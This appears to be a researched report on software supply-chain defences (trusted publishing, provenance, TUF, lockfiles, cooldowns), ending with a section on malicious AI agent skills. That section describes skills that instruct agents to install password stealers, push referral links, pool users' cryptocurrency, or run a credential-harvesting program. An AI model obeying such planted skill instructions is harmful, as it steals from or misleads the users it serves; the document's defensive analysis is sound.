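Red Hat protected its main branch, so nobody could add code there without a review. The attacker instead created a temporary branch (one such branch existed for about a second) and gave it a new workflow with the same filename as the real one. GitHub ran the workflow as soon as it appeared, and npm accepted the malicious release because the account, repository and filename matched the package's settings.

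Neither npm nor PyPI had a field for a branch in its trusted publishing settings. A maintainer can optionally restrict publishing to particular branches by naming a GitHub environment. Proulx infers from the attack's success that Red Hat hadn't done so.

In this case, the provenance recorded a branch with a meaningless name beginning "oidc-". Anyone who had compared it with the branch used for earlier releases could have rejected the package, but users who checked only that the provenance was valid and came from Red Hat's repository would have accepted it. Proulx quotes another researcher, Adnan Khan, who said that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token" (a PAT is a personal access token for a GitHub account).

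Khan is right that stealing a GitHub credential can now be as useful to an attacker as stealing the registry's own token, but his remark is a little too harsh. This attack left a public record of the build that identified the branch and commit, which publishing with an npm token would not have done.

Rebuilding the software independently would have helped against the TanStack attack but probably not the Red Hat one. TanStack's source code was clean, so a clean build of the recorded commit would have differed from the malicious package. The Red Hat attacker had probably put the malware in the temporary branch, so an independent rebuild or an isolated build of that commit would have included it too.

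A simpler defence is to require a person to approve each release. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Proulx says this would have stopped the attack. The feature is optional on npm, while Hex turns on a similar one by default for new packages.

Later on the day the malicious packages were removed from npm, the attacker added files to other branches. The files would run malware when a developer opened the project in the editor VS Code or in an AI agent such as Claude Code. They never passed through npm, so neither trusted publishing nor provenance applied to them.

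Other attackers have obtained valid provenance. In September 2026, the security company CloudSEK found a compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

### SlugFest

The attackers who targeted TanStack and Red Hat first had to get into the right repository. In June 2026, researchers at Bloom Security reported that for some packages an attacker could instead create a repository with the right name. They called the flaw SlugFest, after "slug", GitHub's term for the combined account and repository name, such as example/converter.

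GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the tokens it issues to workflows. Until a package's first successful release through trusted publishing, npm checked only the repository's name and ignored the number. Suppose Example Tools had set up trusted publishing for example/converter but never used it, and later renamed its GitHub account. A stranger could then have registered the old account name, created a repository called converter, added a workflow with the expected filename, and published a new version of the real package.

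Bloom carried out the full attack on a package of its own. The release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Because this repository had exactly the name the maintainer had entered on npm, someone comparing only the names might have noticed nothing wrong.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The average package had only several hundred of those downloads, but a worm can start from one with few downloads. GitHub already blocks reuse of some popular repository names, and Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could have claimed. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

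GitHub confirmed the report within three days but didn't announce a fix until 2 October, almost four months after receiving it. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. The first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). npm also stopped accepting tokens from workflows that start when someone comments on an issue, because strangers can often trigger them.

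The 48-hour limit removes the forgotten settings that made the attack easy. A marketplace designing trusted publishing from scratch could avoid the problem by recording the repository's permanent number when the maintainer first enters its name.

### Adoption across registries

Nesbitt surveyed signing and provenance in October 2026. His summary, which Nesbitt (2026) also includes in his site's feed, covers 28 registries and similar services. Ten of them support trusted publishing. Seven offer provenance attestations for ordinary packages, and two more offer them for a limited selection. These are some of the best-known:

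| Registry | Trusted publishing from | Attestations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm (JavaScript) | GitHub, GitLab, CircleCI | Build provenance and publish attestations, but not from CircleCI |
| PyPI (Python) | GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud, ActiveState | Publish attestations |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | GitHub | Sigstore attestations |
| Maven Central (Java) | None | Optional Sigstore files |
| JSR (JavaScript) | GitHub | Build provenance |
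| Homebrew (Mac and Linux) | Not applicable | GitHub attestations |
| crates.io (Rust) | GitHub, GitLab | None |
| NuGet (.NET) | GitHub, GitLab | None |
| Hex (Elixir and Erlang) | GitHub | Planned |

Maven Central still requires a PGP signature on each file, and an invalid Sigstore file produces only a warning. RubyGems has accepted attestations since November 2024, but its developers didn't add code to create them automatically for releases from GitHub until 2026. Docker is retiring its older signing system, Docker Content Trust, and will shut down its server on 8 December 2026. It suggests Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, as one replacement.

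A registry can support attestations while most of its packages still lack them. *PyPI now supports digital attestations* (Willison) quotes Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature, as saying that roughly 20,000 PyPI packages could produce attestations by default in November 2024. That was under 4% of PyPI's more than half a million projects. These were packages whose next release would have an attestation, and many of them may not have had another release for months. The share has probably grown since then, but the number of registries offering attestations is a poor guide to how much.

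Making attestations automatic has probably done more for adoption than persuading maintainers to sign. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says that automatic attestation was a main goal of the PyPI design, and that Sigstore made it possible because publishers didn't have to manage keys. Projects that already used trusted publishing through the standard GitHub tool only needed a recent version of the tool to produce attestations.

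Adopting SLSA more fully takes more work. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, 2024) examines 1,523 SLSA-related issues, which are public reports or questions about a project, from 233 GitHub repositories. The study used a statistical method to group the issues by topic, then a closer reading to find themes. It identified four major challenges and five strategies for dealing with them. Nesbitt names complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles the study found. People who open an issue about SLSA have at least considered using it, so the study provides little evidence about the many maintainers who have never heard of SLSA.

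The OpenJS Foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, has advised critical projects not to adopt npm's trusted publishing yet. It objects that maintainers have to set up each package by hand, which is impractical for someone with hundreds, and that small differences in spelling can break the configuration. It also points out that tokens can still publish a package after the maintainer sets up trusted publishing, and that an attacker who takes over the npm account can turn the feature off. For these reasons, it says trusted publishing wouldn't have prevented Shai-Hulud.

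The setup work is a reason for npm to improve its tools, but a weak reason for a project with only a few packages to keep using tokens. The objection about leftover tokens is stronger, and the second wave at Ultralytics supports it. So does an attack that began with keyv and related npm packages, three of which together had more than 450 million weekly downloads. Endor Labs, a security company, counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages, and says the attack usually spread through stolen tokens and that those releases had no provenance.

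Registries can refuse leftover tokens. Since January 2026, crates.io has let maintainers turn off token uploads for a package. PyPI still accepts token uploads, but since November 2026 its redesigned project pages have warned visitors when a package has lost the provenance that earlier releases had. The second wave of Ultralytics releases would probably have triggered that warning, but only people who looked at the page before installing would have seen it.

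## What the installing computer checks

A signature or attestation protects a computer only if a program on that computer checks it and refuses to install the release when the check fails. Gaynor writes in *Signatures are like backups* that "only verification matters," and compares an unchecked signature to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. PyPI shows provenance warnings on its project pages (Pogorelec, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, 2026), but the installer, pip, doesn't read those pages.

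The checking program also has to know whose signature to expect. Anyone with a Google account can use Sigstore to put a valid signature on a malicious copy of Example Tools' converter, so the program has to check more than whether the signature is valid. It needs a rule such as "has a signature from the workflow release.yml in the repository example/converter". Somebody has to write such a rule for every package and get it to users by a route that an attacker doesn't control. Debian can ship one key with the operating system, and an Android phone can compare an update with the app it already has. Neither method works for a registry with hundreds of thousands of publishers when a user installs a package for the first time.

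### PGP signatures on PyPI

For years PyPI let authors upload a PGP signature with each file, but pip never checked the signatures. A user who wanted to check one had to download it, look for the author's public key (usually on a public keyserver) and decide whether the key belonged to the author.

*Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports an analysis of the roughly 50,000 signatures uploaded in the previous three years, which were made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were not on the major public keyservers. Nearly half of the others were also unusable, for example because they had expired or had no valid statement of whose they were. Users could have meaningfully checked signatures against only the remaining 36%, or about 385 keys. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. A post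 in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* gives the share of uploads with signatures in 2016 as 4%, so signing was already rare then and declined further.

In May 2023 PyPI stopped accepting new signatures. It still accepts uploads that include one, but silently ignores the signature. Stufft argued that even the small effort of supporting signatures was no longer justified, and his reasoning seems sound. PGP's cryptography still worked, but the keys were hard to find and no common installer looked for them, so a scheme with better cryptography could have ended the same way.

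### What package installers check

In October 2026, Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, published tests of 25 package managers, the programs that fetch and install packages. He simulated an attacker who controls a registry's public servers but doesn't have its private signing keys. Each package manager ran on Ubuntu with its default settings and requested a popular package, into which the test server had inserted malicious code. The attack succeeded if that code ran. The package managers fell into four groups according to how they treat signatures:

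| Does it check signatures? | Package managers |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, by default | Go |
| Only if the user configures or requests it | Bundler, Gem, Gradle, Maven, npm, NuGet |
| The checking code is missing or incomplete | Bun, cpanminus, pip, pnpm, Poetry, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, uv, Yarn |
| There are no signatures to check | Cargo, CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, Conda, Pub, R, SwiftPM, vcpkg |

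npm signs every package, but a user has to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to check the signatures and any attestations. The command examines packages that are already on the disk, so a malicious installation script could have run before the check. npm 12 reduces that danger by blocking such scripts unless the user allows them, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*.

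Installers for Linux distributions, such as Debian's APT, also check signatures by default.

Ryan expects attackers to target the registries' servers if developers' accounts become harder to steal. So far, hijacked accounts and workflows have been the larger danger, as in the axios and TanStack attacks, and npm's signature does not protect against them.

### Gatekeeper on the Mac

Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that checks a downloaded program when the user first opens it. For programs distributed outside the App Store, it relies on notarisation, Apple's automated malware scan:

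1. The developer signs the program with a certificate from Apple, which gives the developer's name.
2. The developer uploads the program to Apple, whose scanner looks for malware and signing mistakes.
3. If the scanner finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket, which is a signed record for that exact version. The developer can attach the ticket to the program, and Apple also keeps a copy online.
4. The user's browser marks the downloaded file as having come from the internet.
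5. When the user opens the program, Gatekeeper sees the mark, checks the signature and the ticket, and asks the user to confirm.

Apple can later withdraw a ticket, and Macs check for withdrawn tickets in the background. Withdrawing a ticket is more precise than revoking a certificate, because Apple can block one malicious version and leave the developer's other programs working.

Scanners miss some malware. In August 2020 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that adware posing as an update to Adobe's Flash Player had passed notarisation. Apple revoked the approval, but within days the same campaign was distributing new copies that had also passed. Revocation limits how long one copy works, but an attacker with another developer account can submit a new one.

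### SmartScreen on Windows

SmartScreen checks how much Microsoft already knows about a program and its signer, and Microsoft doesn't require developers to submit programs for a scan. When a user runs a file that the browser has marked as a download, Windows sends Microsoft the file's digest and information about its signature. SmartScreen blocks files known to be malicious and lets well-known ones run without a warning. For an unfamiliar file, it shows a warning, and the user must click "More info" to see the button that runs the file anyway.

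Suppose Example Tools releases version 1.3 of its converter without a signature. The file has a new digest, so it starts with no reputation, however many people used version 1.2. If the company signs both versions with the same certificate, version 1.3 can benefit from the certificate's reputation. This gives publishers a reason to sign, but anyone who steals the key can use that reputation too. Software from honest new publishers also triggers warnings until enough people have run it anyway.

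Designers must decide what happens when such a check can't finish. In 2022 and 2023, criminals distributing the Magniber ransomware gave their files deliberately malformed signatures. SmartScreen returned an error, and Windows then ran the files without showing a warning. Google's Threat Analysis Group counted more than 100,000 downloads in early 2023. Apple had the opposite problem in November 2020. Macs were trying to check developers' certificates online, and a slow server made programs on many of them take minutes to open.

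Both systems also depend on the mark the browser adds. Command-line tools such as npm, pip and git generally don't add it, so the operating system rarely applies these checks to packages from a registry.

### How people respond to warnings

The best large-scale evidence on how people respond to security warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past 7% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome. For warnings about a website's faulty certificate, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. So people heeded most malware warnings, contrary to the common belief that nobody reads them, but in Chrome they ignored most certificate warnings. False alarms may be part of the reason, since a faulty certificate is usually an administrator's mistake.

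The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters too. Felt and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent. Nearly 30% more of the people who saw it stayed away from the site, but the researchers failed in their other aim of making people understand the danger.

Repetition makes a warning less effective, however it is designed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans showing a large drop in visual processing by the second time people saw the same warning.

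None of these studies tested Gatekeeper or SmartScreen. People may be more likely to ignore a warning about a program they chose to download than one about a web page, especially if the download page told them to expect the warning and how to get past it. Mac malware has often included such instructions. In 2024 Apple removed the shortcut that many of those instructions relied on, and users now have to approve an unnotarised program in the system settings. Both this change and Google's 24-hour procedure for unregistered Android apps rely more on inconvenience than on the wording of the warning.

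### Old software with a valid signature

Suppose version 1.1 of the converter has a flaw that lets a booby-trapped document take over the computer, and version 1.2 fixes it. The signature on 1.1 is still valid. As University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* explains, a package manager trusts signed packages "essentially" forever. An attacker who controls a mirror can exploit this without forging anything:

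- **Rollback:** The mirror offers 1.1 to new users as if it were the latest version.
- **Freeze:** The mirror keeps sending existing users the old list of packages, so they never learn of 1.2.
- **Mix-and-match:** The mirror combines the new converter with an old, vulnerable version of a library it needs. Both have valid signatures, but the marketplace never offered them together.

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers and found all of them open to freeze attacks. APT and two others had the strongest arrangement, with one signature covering the whole package list, but even they didn't check whether a newly downloaded list was older than the previous one. Most package managers refused to replace an installed package with an older version, so rollback attacks worked mainly against new installations.

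The researchers used false credentials to apply to run official mirrors for five Linux distributions, and all five approved their applications. They recommended that package managers refuse any list that is older than the last one seen or past its expiry date.

### The Update Framework

That work led to The Update Framework (TUF), a design for update systems intended to withstand the theft of some of their keys. TUF's specification divides signing among four roles. The table shows what each might sign for a small marketplace on 3 March 2026, the day it lists version 1.2 of the converter. The library that the converter needs has its own publisher and list.

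| Role | Signed statement | Expires | Signatures needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Version 1: which keys count for each role | 1 March 2027 | Two of three offline keys |
| Targets | Version 8 of the converter list: digest and size of converter 1.2 | 1 June 2026 | Two of three offline keys |
| Snapshot | Version 21: the converter list is at version 8 and the library list at version 5 | 10 March 2026 | One key |
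| Timestamp | Version 340: digest of snapshot 21 | 4 March 2026 | One online key |

If a mirror sends snapshot 20 in a rollback attempt, a computer that has already received snapshot 21 rejects it because its number is lower. A new computer has no earlier number to compare, but it rejects the old snapshot once its accompanying timestamp has expired.

In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending the files from 2 March. The version numbers don't go down, but the timestamp expires the next day, so a computer whose clock is right can detect that it isn't getting current information. TUF can't force a hostile mirror to deliver the fix, but the installer can then try another mirror or alert the user.

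A mix-and-match attack fails because snapshot 21 requires version 5 of the library list, so the computer rejects version 4.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a server has to use it every day. As Nesbitt explains, a thief can't use it to add a package or change a digest. The thief could prolong a freeze by renewing the statement that an old snapshot is current, but only until the snapshot expires on 10 March.

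Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold one of the three root keys, and someone steals Ana's. The thief can't sign a valid root file with that key alone. Ben and Chloe sign version 2 of the root file, which replaces Ana's key with a new one, and users' computers accept it because two of the three old keys have signed it. This would also work if Ana had only lost her key.

Requiring two of three signatures is a compromise between the risks of theft and loss. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance of losing at least two is the same if each key is as likely to be lost as stolen. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk from theft to about 0.01%, but there would be about a 14% chance of losing at least one key, which would stop the marketplace from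 signing. These figures don't hold if all three keys are in the same office, because the thefts or losses would no longer be independent. If thieves get two keys, the marketplace has to deliver new root keys by some other route, and the specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware.

TUF is harder to run for a large open registry. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) found that existing protection against rollback would make each user of a busy registry download lists two to three times the size of an average package. The paper's alternative uses a more compact record of version numbers. A registry that accepts uploads at all hours also can't wait for two people to fetch their keys, so it has to keep some of the targets keys online or ask publishers to sign their own lists. SonarSource notes that Python's developers have discussed both designs, with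 the registry signing in PEP 458 and authors signing in PEP 480.

Sigstore distributes its trust anchors through TUF, and five people hold the root keys. Docker Content Trust also used TUF, but Docker's client checked signatures only if the user turned the check on.

### Lockfiles and Go's checksum database

Pinning means recording the exact version or digest to install. Many package managers do this in a lockfile, which lists every package a project uses, including the dependencies of its dependencies. If Example Tools stores the lockfile with its source code, all the company's programmers and build servers can check that they get the same bytes.

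In Ryan's tests, only Go and vcpkg, a package manager for C and C++, verified every download. Nine others, including npm, Cargo and uv, did so if a lockfile was present. Five, including pip, needed extra steps, and nine didn't verify downloads at all. Some package managers had become stricter shortly before the tests, and others have done so since. Nesbitt reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, now rejects lockfile entries that have no digest, so an attacker can no longer avoid the check by deleting the digest.

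Pinning a version number without a digest is weaker than pinning both. A Python release can contain several files for different types of computer, and until July 2026 someone with a stolen PyPI token could add a malicious file to a release that users had trusted for years. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. According to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), there was no confirmed case of this attack on PyPI.

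A lockfile can't check a package the first time a project installs it, because the lockfile has no recorded digest to compare with the download. Go's checksum database covers this case. When a programmer first downloads a version, the Go command fetches its digest from the database, along with proof that the digest is in the public log. It compares the digest with the download, then records the digest in the go.sum file for later checks.

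Keeping versions unchanged can also help an attacker. In 2021 someone published a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a Go database package, and Google's module mirror stored a copy. The attacker then replaced the code in the source repository with harmless code. Anyone who reviewed the repository after that would have seen nothing wrong, but the mirror kept serving the malicious version until the security company Socket reported it in 2025.

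### Names that nobody can reuse

Digests identify files, but people choose packages by name. If a publisher deletes a package and the registry lets somebody else take the name, old instructions and scripts will lead users to the new owner's package. SlugFest relied on the same weakness in GitHub's account names.

PyPI allows the names of deleted projects to be reused. In 2024 the security company JFrog counted about 22,000 deleted packages whose names an attacker could have registered, and reported that someone had already exploited one. A lockfile that records digests would have blocked the substituted package, but a plain install or upgrade command would not have.

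Handing over abandoned packages causes a similar problem. The Arch User Repository, a collection of build recipes for Arch Linux, used to let any member adopt a package that had no maintainer. Nesbitt reports that it ended this practice in 2026 after two takeovers.

The safest rule is never to reissue a name. The registry loses very little except some good names, which speculators could make unavailable by registering and then deleting them. A registry can make exceptions by hand when a new owner has a good claim.

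### Waiting before installing

The npm attacks described earlier spread through new versions, and a lockfile doesn't protect a project that updates to one of them. Programs such as GitHub's Dependabot look for new versions and propose changes to the lockfile, so they can record the digest of a malicious release minutes after it appears. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes these programs ignore any version younger than a set age.

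The case for waiting is that other people usually find malicious versions of popular packages quickly. William Woodruff, a security engineer who popularised the idea in November 2025, examined ten attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the malicious version was available for less than a week in eight of them. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a review of 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which waiting could have blocked most of the short-lived releases. In September 2025, for example, malicious versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads were available for about two hours.

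Both reviews leave out undiscovered and lesser-known attacks, so they probably overstate how quickly people find malware. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. The XZ Utils backdoor had been in public releases for about five weeks when the Microsoft engineer found it.

Few projects adopted a waiting period when they had to set it up themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 adopted a waiting period in the feature's first ten months, and most of those that kept it chose seven days. Many of the adoptions made for security reasons were prompted by a warning from another tool. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default, which will probably get far more projects to wait than the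 optional setting did.

A setting also has to work in every tool. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project required a seven-day wait, but its version of pnpm was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) adds that credentials stolen through the package contributed to a malicious release of Nx's editor extension a week later. npm and pnpm now stop with an error on settings they don't recognise. *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (ekse, 2026) shows that Rust's package manager, Cargo, gained a waiting period in version 1.100, but that older versions only print a warning and install the package anyway.

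The publication date must come from someone the attacker doesn't control. For GitHub actions, which are reusable workflow steps, Dependabot uses the date of the source-code change instead of the release date, so a change made 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Programmers can also give a change any date, so an attacker could backdate one.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson) argues that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. This objection would be strong if only victims found malware, but security companies scan new releases without putting them into real use, and npm has scanned packages at publication since July 2026. Waiting gives these scanners time to work. If everyone waited, though, the attacks that scanners miss would take longer to find.

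### Delaying security fixes

A waiting period that blocks a malicious version for a week also delays a security fix by a week. Attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong with the old version, so the delay is most dangerous just after the release.

Waiting to install updates makes a project safer if it prevents more risk from malicious updates than it adds by delaying security fixes. As a rough example, suppose a project has a 2% chance each year of picking up a malicious update, and a seven-day wait would block 80% of them. Waiting then reduces the yearly risk by 1.6 percentage points. Suppose the project also receives ten security fixes a year, and each day without one carries a 0.01% chance of a break-in. Delaying all ten by seven days adds about 0.7 points, so waiting is worthwhile. If the daily chance were 0.05%, the delay would add about 3.5 points, and the project would be safer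 not waiting.

Most tools try to avoid the problem by exempting security fixes. Dependabot's security updates still open immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). If the exemption covered nine of the ten fixes in the example, the risk added by waiting would fall to 0.07 points, or 0.35 at the higher daily risk, and waiting would be the better choice in both cases.

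The exemption works only if someone has published an advisory, a public notice of the flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examines Java projects, finds that most of the delay in adopting a security release comes before anyone proposes the update. Projects adopted fixes sooner when their bots proposed every new version than when their bots waited for an advisory. A general waiting period removes part of that advantage when a maintainer releases a fix before publishing the advisory.

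Black Kite's *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (2026) found that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before public disclosure. Black Kite sells risk-monitoring services, and its average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it reveals little about the many they never use. Still, each extra day of waiting matters when an attack is already under way.

Exemptions can also let malware through. Hex lifts the wait for a package when an advisory covers the version a project has installed. If an attacker hijacked that package's account at the same time, the project could install a malicious release without the wait. Exempting only the fixed version named in the advisory would be safer. Cargo similarly lets a programmer manually accept one exact version early, and records the choice in the lockfile.

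## Attacks on skill marketplaces and what signing would have stopped

Signatures, lockfiles and checksum databases work best against attackers other than the publisher, but the attacker behind a malicious agent skill is usually its publisher. Researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills since January 2026, thousands by some counts, and in the best-documented cases the attackers uploaded them from accounts they had opened themselves.

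### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of bad skills range from 0.16% to 26%, mainly because researchers counted different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness or a risky habit, such as installing a package without specifying an exact version. A suspicious skill matches a pattern that also occurs in malware. A confirmed malicious skill is one that somebody has examined and judged deliberately harmful.

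*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, flagging 8,126 of 31,132 skills (26.1%) as "vulnerable". The study uses that word to cover deliberate malice, careless programming and merely dangerous habits. The researchers collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in December 2025, then removed duplicates, deleted skills and near-empty files. Their software searched the remaining code and text for risky patterns, and a language model then judged the matches.

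About half of the flagged skills had only minor problems, but 1,619 (5.2% of the sample) had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice. They reviewed the 87 riskiest by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23. At that rate, about 430 of the 1,619 would be malicious, or 1.4% of the sample. The real share was probably lower, since the 87 were the worst cases. However, 17% of the skills first collected had disappeared before the researchers could download them, and malicious skills were probably overrepresented among those.

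An overlapping team then tried to separate malice from carelessness by running the skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, took 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. A search for known patterns marked 4,287 skills (4.4%) as suspicious.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. In 762 cases something happened that deserved a closer look.
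3. Two researchers reviewed those cases independently and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the total.

The marketplaces removed 147 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills within 30 days. The true total could be far higher than 157. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed, 1.9% turned out to be attacks they had missed, and another 93.2% contained code that had stayed dormant during the test. The study doesn't establish how much of that dormant code is malicious.

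Companies that sell security tools have published higher counts. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, technical report) at Snyk, which recommends its own scanner to readers, scanned 3,984 skills that had at some time been on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The scanner found a critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%). The team confirmed 76 as malicious by hand but didn't have time to review everything the scanner had flagged.

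The 76 skills are 1.9% of Snyk's sample, about twelve times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. The choice of marketplace probably explains much of the difference. ClawHub takes uploads directly from publishers, and a malware campaign was targeting it that week, whereas skills.rest and SkillsMP index public GitHub repositories. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh.

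Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the largest sample, from the antivirus company ESET.

| Source | Skills examined | Flagged | Judged malicious | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 8,126 "vulnerable" (26.1%) | 23 of the 87 reviewed by hand | Mostly university researchers |
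| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 suspicious (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) | Mostly university researchers |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 with a critical issue (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) | Security company with its own scanner |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | About 25,000 suspicious (2.8%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) | Security company |

JFrog, which stores and scans software for companies, counted 969 malicious skills in an analysis of 18.2 billion software files, according to *JFrog report surfaces need for rapid DevSecOps change in AI era*. Those files were of all kinds, not just skills, so the count can't be turned into a percentage of skills. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the manual for a skill scanner it sells, uses "malicious" only for behaviour JFrog has high-confidence proof of, and "suspicious" for behaviour that might be harmless.

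*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), from Google's malware-checking service VirusTotal, covers 35,878 skills submitted for analysis. People may be more likely to submit skills that worry them, so this sample can't show what share of a marketplace's skills are malicious.

Most installations are of a few hundred popular skills, so these percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious one. One malicious skill that becomes among the most installed matters more than a thousand with no users.

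### ClawHub, January to May 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that was called Clawdbot and Moltbot in its first weeks. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* dates the first batch of 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January 2026. A second group of 386 followed between 31 January and 2 February. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and all used the same server.

Trend Micro, a security company, traced one infection from the start. The SKILL.md file looked normal except that it required installing a "prerequisite". This was Atomic, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* points out that many of the skills contained instructions for downloading malware rather than the malware itself.

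Counts of the campaign's malicious skills vary by date and by who counted them. Koi Security found 341, and VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported "hundreds". SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* cites a count of 1,184 from the Chinese security company Antiy. These lists overlap, so adding the counts together would count some skills more than once.

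SC Media also reports that the attackers had registered as ClawHub developers. They didn't steal anyone's account or alter anyone's files. If ClawHub had required signatures but accepted keys that anyone could make for free, the attackers could have made a key and signed their skills with it.

ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal check its skills. In June 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious skills that had nonetheless been available on ClawHub at some point between February and May. Three delivered password-stealing malware, and the other two made money in less familiar ways.

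One skill, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to give the user the publisher's referral links. Unit 42 doesn't report that the skill stole anything from the computer, but a user who asked for neutral advice got an advertisement, and the publisher could change the products at any time without changing the skill.

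The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator then bought the token at its lowest price before allocating any to the agents. Unit 42 calls this fraud.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. A ban barely hinders someone who can open another account in minutes.

### The Paperclip clones

In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of a real project. Paperclip is a popular AI tool whose publisher uses the GitHub name paperclipai. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

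- **2 July:** The attacker registered the domain getpaperclipp.com, opened a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai and copied Paperclip's entire repository into it.
- **5 July:** The copied skills appeared on skills.sh. They were identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installations.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills alone.
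- **11 July:** The attacker added a setup document to the skills, which told agents to download and run a program. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and login files and sent what it found to the attacker. One of the skills was eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day.
- **2 August:** Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

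By then the skills showed more than 1.7 million installations in total. Zenity, a security company, says that these are not separate users and that it doesn't know how many people were affected. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises research by Orca Security, which found that anyone could inflate the installation counts in one skill marketplace without logging in. Zenity doesn't report that this attacker did so, but counts that can be inflated this way are poor evidence of a skill's popularity and even weaker evidence of its safety.

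Pinning would have helped some users. Anyone who installed a clean skill on 5 July and recorded its digest would have kept the clean files, or at least seen that an update had changed them. But someone who first installed it on 12 July would have pinned the malicious version.

A waiting period would have helped less than it does on npm. A loader that ignored new versions for seven days would have accepted the 11 July version on 18 July, about two weeks before anyone removed it. The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI that month, and other people spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. Waiting only helps if someone examines the new version in the meantime, and in July 2026 far fewer people seem to have been examining skills than PyPI packages.

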